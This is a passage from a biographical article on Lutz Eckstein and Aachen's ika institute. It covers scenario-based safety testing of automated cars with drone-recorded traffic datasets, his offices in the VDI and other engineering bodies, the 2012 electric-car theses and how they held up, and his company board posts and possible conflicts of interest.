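Both cases belong to the same logical scenario, which has three parameters: the gap and the two speeds. Ten values for each give 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 concrete cases. With three more parameters, such as road friction, there would be a million. Many are trivial and some are hopeless, so engineers concentrate on those in between. They also need a standard for passing, since it makes little sense to fail a car for a crash nobody could have avoided. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping sets one by comparing the system with a model of a competent, careful human driver.

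A thousand results still don't amount to a crash rate, because the cases aren't equally common. For that, each one needs a weight:

P = Σ pᵢ × cᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of real cut-ins that resemble case i, and cᵢ is 1 if the test car crashes in that case and 0 if it doesn't. P is the estimated chance of a crash per cut-in. The simulation supplies cᵢ, but pᵢ has to come from observing real traffic.

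### highD and the datasets that followed

ika's best-known contribution to that problem is probably highD, a dataset of motorway traffic that Krajewski, Bock, Kloeker and Eckstein published in 2018. Researchers had previously relied mostly on cars fitted with sensors, which record only their immediate surroundings, or on roadside cameras, where a truck can hide the car behind it. The Aachen team filmed from a drone hovering beside the motorway. From above, vehicles rarely hide one another, and drivers are unlikely to notice that anyone is measuring them.

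The drone recorded about 420 metres of road in high-resolution video at 25 frames a second. A neural network found the vehicles in each frame, and other software linked the detections into tracks and smoothed them. Position errors were typically under ten centimetres. From 16.5 hours of video at six sites, the team extracted the paths of about 110,000 vehicles, including about 5,600 complete lane changes. Researchers can take every cut-in from these tracks and count how often drivers leave a gap of 20 metres or of five.

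The method has limits. A car at 30 m/s crosses 420 metres in 14 seconds, so the data can't show what a driver did a minute earlier. Drones need daylight and reasonable weather, but many difficult situations involve darkness or rain. The vehicles in highD covered about 45,000 kilometres, roughly a ten-thousandth of the distance in the RAND calculation. The dataset therefore covers ordinary driving well but contains very little about the rare events that cause deaths.

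Later datasets applied the method to other kinds of road:

| Dataset | Year | Where | Road users | Hours of video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD | 2018 | six motorway sites | 110,000 | 16.5 |
| inD | 2020 | four urban junctions | 11,500 | 10 |
| rounD | 2020 | three roundabouts | 13,700 | 6 |
| exiD | 2022 | seven motorway entries and exits | 69,000 | 16 |

The junctions matter most for a vehicle like the UNICARagil taxi, because they include pedestrians and cyclists, who follow lanes much less strictly than cars. Eckstein is listed last on the highD paper, the usual place for the head of a group. This suggests that he supervised the work and Krajewski and the others developed the method.

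### Can a list of scenarios ever be complete?

The main objection to scenario-based testing is that an automated car may pass every test and then meet a situation that no one thought to include. Testing by miles driven at least samples the real world, including situations that engineers failed to imagine.

Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024) respond to this in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*. They distinguish completeness from coverage, which are often confused. Completeness is roughly whether the scheme of categories has a place for everything relevant that can happen, while coverage is whether the tests and data fill those categories well enough. They break the claim "this scheme is sufficiently complete" into smaller claims, each with its own evidence, so a critic can challenge a particular step. They try this out on the junction data in inD.

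This is better than asserting that a catalogue is large enough, but data of that size can support only a modest conclusion. If ten hours of video contained nothing outside the scheme, unknown situations could still occur about once every three hours at the same junctions, by the same rule of three as before (3 / 10). Ruling out something that happens once in 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours of video. The argument can narrow down what might be missing, but finding the rest requires monitoring cars after their release.

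Choosing realistic parameters is a separate problem. In real traffic, people tend to leave larger gaps when they drive faster, so a program that draws the gap and speeds independently will produce many cut-ins that hardly ever occur. *scenario.center* (Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein, 2024) describes a database that automatically finds scenarios in recorded traffic and can generate new test cases from them. ika's *Presentations and articles* also lists a 2025 report for the European project V4SAFETY on generating baseline scenarios. Researchers first simulate traffic without a new safety system, which is the baseline, then add the system and compare the number of crashes. An unrealistic baseline therefore leads to an unrealistic estimate of the system's benefit. Eckstein was one of the report's twelve authors, who came from institutions in several countries.

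German industry has moved in a similar direction. In November 2023 a consortium of 22 partners presented the results of VVM, a project on verification and validation methods. ika describes the outcome as the first model for the safety proof that automated driving systems in cities need for approval.

### Confused drivers and humanoid ones

Most automated driving systems on sale still need a human driver. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away under certain conditions but has to take over when the car requests it. Drivers can easily lose track of which level applies. AutHUMate, a European project that Aachen coordinates, started in May 2026 and is developing a system that monitors the driver and adapts its warnings and coaching to the situation. Stefan Ladwig, who heads traffic psychology at ika, initiated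 the project. ika paraphrases Eckstein as seeing it, in light of recent incidents with Tesla and Xiaomi systems, as a chance to explore design principles for trustworthy interaction. The work is close to Eckstein's old job at BMW, but drivers now have to understand what the car is doing as well as find the right menu.

The headline of ika's *Straßenverkehr der Zukunft* (2026) is a question about whether humanoid robots will take over driving. It includes no answer and no speaker's name, so it is not evidence that Eckstein expects this to happen.

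A robot that could use a steering wheel and pedals might automate cars already on the road, without new wiring or approval for each model. But it would see only what is visible from the driver's seat, and its arms and legs would add delay and more parts that can fail. Engineers would also have to test each robot with each type of car, because brakes and steering differ. UNICARagil instead used sensors at the corners of the vehicle and software that controls the wheels directly.

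## Offices in engineering bodies and public positions, 2010 to 2026

When Eckstein took over the institute at the start of 2010, he also became chair of the advisory board of fka, the institute's affiliated company, according to ika. Such a board usually advises a company's managers, and the company's articles determine whether it can also block their decisions. Most of his later offices similarly give him influence over what a group of experts discusses and recommends, but little power to give orders.

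| Office | Start | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the fka advisory board | 2010 | on the board at the end of 2020, unclear since |
| Chair of WKM, a society of professors | by 2012 | not on ika's list of current offices |
| Speaker for mobility and transport research at RWTH | 2015 | on ika's list |
| Chair of the VDI's vehicle and traffic technology society | January 2018 | in office in June 2021, not on ika's list now |
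| Member of the transport ministry's scientific advisory board | September 2021 | first term runs to August 2027 |
| Scientific head of North Rhine-Westphalia's network for automated and connected mobility | unclear | on ika's list |
| President of the VDI | January 2023 | in office |

In May 2026, ika's list still named him as coordinator of UNICARagil, which had ended three years earlier. His posts at RWTH and in the state network are therefore less certain than the VDI presidency.

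### What the offices involve

WKM (Wissenschaftliche Gesellschaft für Kraftfahrzeug- und Motorentechnik) is a society of professors of vehicle and engine technology at German, Austrian and Swiss universities. Its chair can organise a joint statement but has no authority over the members' research. The speaker's post at RWTH is also a coordinating role, for mobility researchers from different fields.

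The VDI's society for vehicle and traffic technology, VDI-FVT, covers trains, ships and aircraft as well as cars. ika's *Prof. Dr. Lutz Eckstein ab 2018 neuer Vorsitzender der VDI-FVT* (2017) reports that its advisory board unanimously elected Eckstein chair on 12 May 2017, after he had been a member for five years. The society had been divided by type of transport. During his first year as chair, it reorganised to add topics that concern every type, such as drives, automation and safety. This lets railway engineers, for example, learn from carmakers' findings on automated driving. Imhof (2018), in *Interdisziplinär*, credits the change to all the departments together.

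The transport ministry's scientific advisory board has existed since 1949. It chooses its own members and the minister formally appoints them, according to RWTH Aachen's *Lutz Eckstein in Wissenschaftlichen Beirat des Bundesministeriums für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021). This makes it hard for a minister to fill the board with supporters, but the minister can ignore its advice.

The VDI presidency is the most prominent of these offices. VDI's *Impressum / Anbieterkennzeichnung* lists the president, the director and the chair of the financial advisory board as the association's legal representatives. The director, Adrian Willig, is the managing member of the executive committee, so Eckstein represents the VDI but does not run its daily business.

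### Eleven theses on electric cars

On 27 September 2012, 28 WKM professors published eleven "facts, theses and forecasts" on electric mobility. Eckstein coordinated the work as chair. Four days later he was due to speak for vehicle research at Chancellor Angela Merkel's electric car summit in Berlin. The government wanted Germany to be the leading supplier of electric cars and the leading market for them by 2020.

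The professors were more cautious, mainly because of cost. ika's *28 Professoren der WKM äußern sich zur Zukunft der Elektromobilität* (2012) estimates that a battery car with a range of 150 kilometres cost its owner 5,000 to 11,000 euros more over four years than a comparable conventional car. At the average mileage they gave for a second car, about 13,000 kilometres a year, the higher figure comes to

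11,000 / (4 × 13,000) ≈ 0.21 euros per kilometre

The battery made up 30 to 40 percent of the vehicle's cost, so the professors expected pure battery cars to serve at first only as second or third cars. They saw more potential in plug-in hybrids and in electric cars with a range extender, a small engine that generates electricity when the battery runs low. A modest battery would cover short daily trips, and the engine would cover the occasional long one and heat the cabin. They predicted that by 2030 even most electric cars would have a combustion engine.

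This last forecast looks wrong. In 2025 German buyers registered about 545,000 new battery cars and 311,000 plug-in hybrids. Range extenders have become popular in China but hardly sell in Germany. Kreis Düren's *ATC*, a report on the Aldenhoven test track for 2023, states that the development of new drives clearly focuses on battery cars and that many carmakers plan at most one more generation of engines. The professors had said that the outcome depended on a drastic fall in battery prices. Prices did fall drastically, probably faster than the professors expected, since they still saw a cost gap of about 5,000 euros in 2020.

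Their other predictions were more accurate. They predicted that the great majority of vehicles would keep a combustion engine for the foreseeable future, and about four in five new cars in Germany still had one in 2025. They expected fuel cells to play no significant role before 2030, and Kreis Düren also expects hydrogen to remain a niche in cars. They also predicted double-digit growth for electric bicycles, whose German sales had risen from about 100,000 in 2008 to more than 300,000 in 2011. By the early 2020s, sales were around two million a year.

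The thesis on incentives is harder to judge. The professors argued that money alone would not make electric cars attractive, and suggested free parking, use of bus lanes and access to restricted zones. Germany later paid buyers a subsidy, which it ended abruptly in late 2023, and registrations of battery cars fell by more than a quarter the following year. Money evidently mattered a lot, though it may still not have been enough by itself. Eckstein shares responsibility for the statement's forecasts, good and bad, with 27 colleagues.

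### Demands as VDI president

The VDI unanimously re-elected Eckstein as its president in December 2025. Its announcement on idw, *Prof. Lutz Eckstein als VDI-Präsident wiedergewählt*, quotes him as calling for "den Mut zu größeren Zügen" (the courage to make bigger moves).

In February 2025, the VDI itself sent members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, 32 pages of more specific recommendations. It described a backlog of investment in new technologies, obstructive bureaucracy and an ageing workforce, and called for a faster energy transition and more support for AI research and its applications.

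Eckstein spoke again about bureaucracy at the VDI's parliamentary evening in Berlin on 10 November 2026. According to Eder's *VDI-Präsident Eckstein* (2026), he said, "Wir brauchen mehr Vertrauen in die Forschung" (we need more trust in research). The VDI wants less paperwork so that Germany can catch up in innovation, venture capital and the training of new engineers.

He was speaking as president, and the demand has support among the members. In VDI's survey *Mitgliederumfrage zur Bundestagswahl 2025* (2025), which received almost 10,000 responses to some questions, cutting red tape in innovation funding was the most popular proposal on innovation and Germany as a business location. Such a change would benefit many engineers and also ika, which depends partly on public grants.

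The Aldenhoven test track, which RWTH part-owns, shows why some checks on who benefits from public money are still needed, even though reducing the paperwork is sensible. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia and the European Union paid for much of the track, which was meant especially for small and medium-sized companies without one of their own. In 2015 the state's auditors found nothing wrong with how the operating company had carried out the project, but noted that these smaller companies were not the main users. The operator then agreed to do more to attract them.

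### Automated driving and artificial intelligence

Eckstein's most detailed views on the safety of automated cars are in ika's research papers on scenario-based testing. In his VDI roles he has mostly hosted other speakers. On 2 July 2025 he welcomed the audience at a VDI conference before Richard Damm, president of the Federal Motor Transport Authority, spoke about how Germany approves automated driving and might do so in future (VDI Wissensforum, *Fahrerassistenzsysteme und Automatisiertes Fahren 2025*, 2025). In June 2026 he chaired the next conference in the series, in Stuttgart, with contributions from Volkswagen, the testing company TÜV Rheinland and others. A chair can influence which questions engineers and officials discuss, but his part in these events doesn't show who he thinks should approve automated cars.

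The VDI has tended to promote automated driving. While Eckstein chaired VDI-FVT, the VDI ran a campaign on the technology, including a YouTube video, in response to a critical public debate. In 2025 it received between 220,000 and 230,000 euros of federal money to organise events for MIAMy, a project whose main aim is to bring autonomous vehicles to market faster.

The managers of the Aldenhoven test track were more cautious, reporting that enthusiasm for automated driving had cooled noticeably in 2023 because developing the systems, and above all proving them safe, had taken far more work than expected. Their head, Micha Lesemann, is also ika's managing chief engineer, according to ika's *Aldenhoven Testing Center (ATC)*, so this view came from within Eckstein's own circle. An engineer can consistently want a faster launch and think safety is hard to prove, but a campaign that conveys only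 the case for a faster launch gives the public an incomplete picture.

The VDI, rather than Eckstein personally, has taken the clearest position on AI in engineering. In June 2025 it presented a study of how generative AI, which produces text, images or code, affects engineers' work. The engineers surveyed liked the idea of AI that assists them or that they supervise, but rejected AI that works unsupervised. The VDI's *Auswirkungen generativer KI auf die Arbeit in Ingenieurberufen* (2025) recommends not yet using generative AI in processes that need continuous human control and where mistakes could have serious consequences.

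Germany's Federal Chamber of Engineers (BIngK) describes AI as a powerful tool in *Die Verantwortung von Ingenieuren im Zeitalter von KI* (2026), but stresses that people and companies remain liable for the buildings they plan. An engineer who wanted an AI system to help calculate the load on a bridge would probably have to wait under the VDI's advice, while the chamber's approach would allow the engineer to use the system, check that the result is plausible and sign for it.

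Liability gives engineers a strong reason to check, but it doesn't ensure they can spot a mistake, so the chamber wants training to strengthen basic engineering knowledge. Training in AI itself may also be lacking. According to a March 2026 headline in PROCESS's *VDI Verein Deutscher Ingenieure e.V*, 80 percent of engineers see a great need for it.

Eckstein has made no known public statement on the risks of general AI.

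### Company posts and independence

The fullest official record of his company posts, paragon's *Annual Report 2020*, lists him at the end of 2020 as chair of the supervisory board of paragon, a publicly traded car supplier whose group had about 1,000 employees. He also sat on the supervisory board of the Aldenhoven test track and the advisory boards of fka and VOSS Holding, and was managing director of Driving Innovation GmbH.

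A German supervisory board oversees a company's managers and examines its accounts. In 2020 the paragon group lost 44.7 million euros, and its auditors saw significant doubt about whether it could continue in business. Its three-member supervisory board held four meetings and four conference calls that year, several of them about whether the company had enough cash.

The board stated in its report, which Eckstein signed, that neither its members nor the managers had any conflicts of interest that year. The accounts partly support this. They list payments to firms connected with the other two members but none to Eckstein, and the three together held only 4,000 shares, less than 0.1 percent of the total. However, a research contract with ika might not appear there, because the institute belongs to the university. Iris Gräßler has chaired the board since 31 August 2021, according to paragon's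 *Erklärung zur Unternehmensführung* (2025). Eckstein's term on the ministry's advisory board began the next day, but there is no evidence of a connection.

The district of Düren owns 51 percent of the test track company and RWTH 49 percent, though the customers are mainly carmakers, their suppliers and the engineering firms that work for them. The district lists only its own representatives on the supervisory board, so it is unclear whether Eckstein still has a seat.

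Ties like these can improve applied research. A new steering system needs real motors and sensors, and a researcher who knows what suppliers can build at a reasonable price is less likely to spend years on something nobody can manufacture. The test track also makes joint projects between competing carmakers easier because it is a neutral site. According to Kreis Düren, carmakers in such projects dislike testing on each other's grounds.

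The risk is that companies influence which questions researchers ask, even if they never interfere with the results. A maker of new controls has good reason to pay for a trial of sidesticks, but hardly anyone has a commercial reason to pay for a study of whether drivers need them. Eckstein's roles also overlap. He advises the transport ministry, leads an association that lobbies the federal government and runs an institute that works for the car industry, and all three organisations have an interest in the rules for automated driving. None of these records suggests that a company dictated his advice. Disclosure helps outsiders judge that advice but doesn't remove the overlap. The ministry's board chooses its own members, which protects it from the minister, but it could still end up with many experts who have similar ties.

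The VDI itself depends much less on companies. Its entry in the federal lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) lists about 125,000 individual members and 686 organisations. The VDI received roughly 12.75 million euros from their fees in 2025 and about 455,000 euros in donations. The two largest donors were foundations that support technical education, one of them linked by name to the testing company TÜV SÜD.

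Eckstein is one of 27 people listed in the Lobbyregister as lobbying for the VDI, which lobbies only on its own behalf. In 2025 the VDI spent between 450,000 and 460,000 euros on lobbying and employed the equivalent of 3.1 full-time staff for it, up from between 400,000 and 410,000 euros and 2.9 staff the year before, according to an earlier entry in the register. It also received ten public grants together worth about 2.5 million euros. Nearly two-thirds of that money came from the environment ministry for a commission that sets clean air standards.
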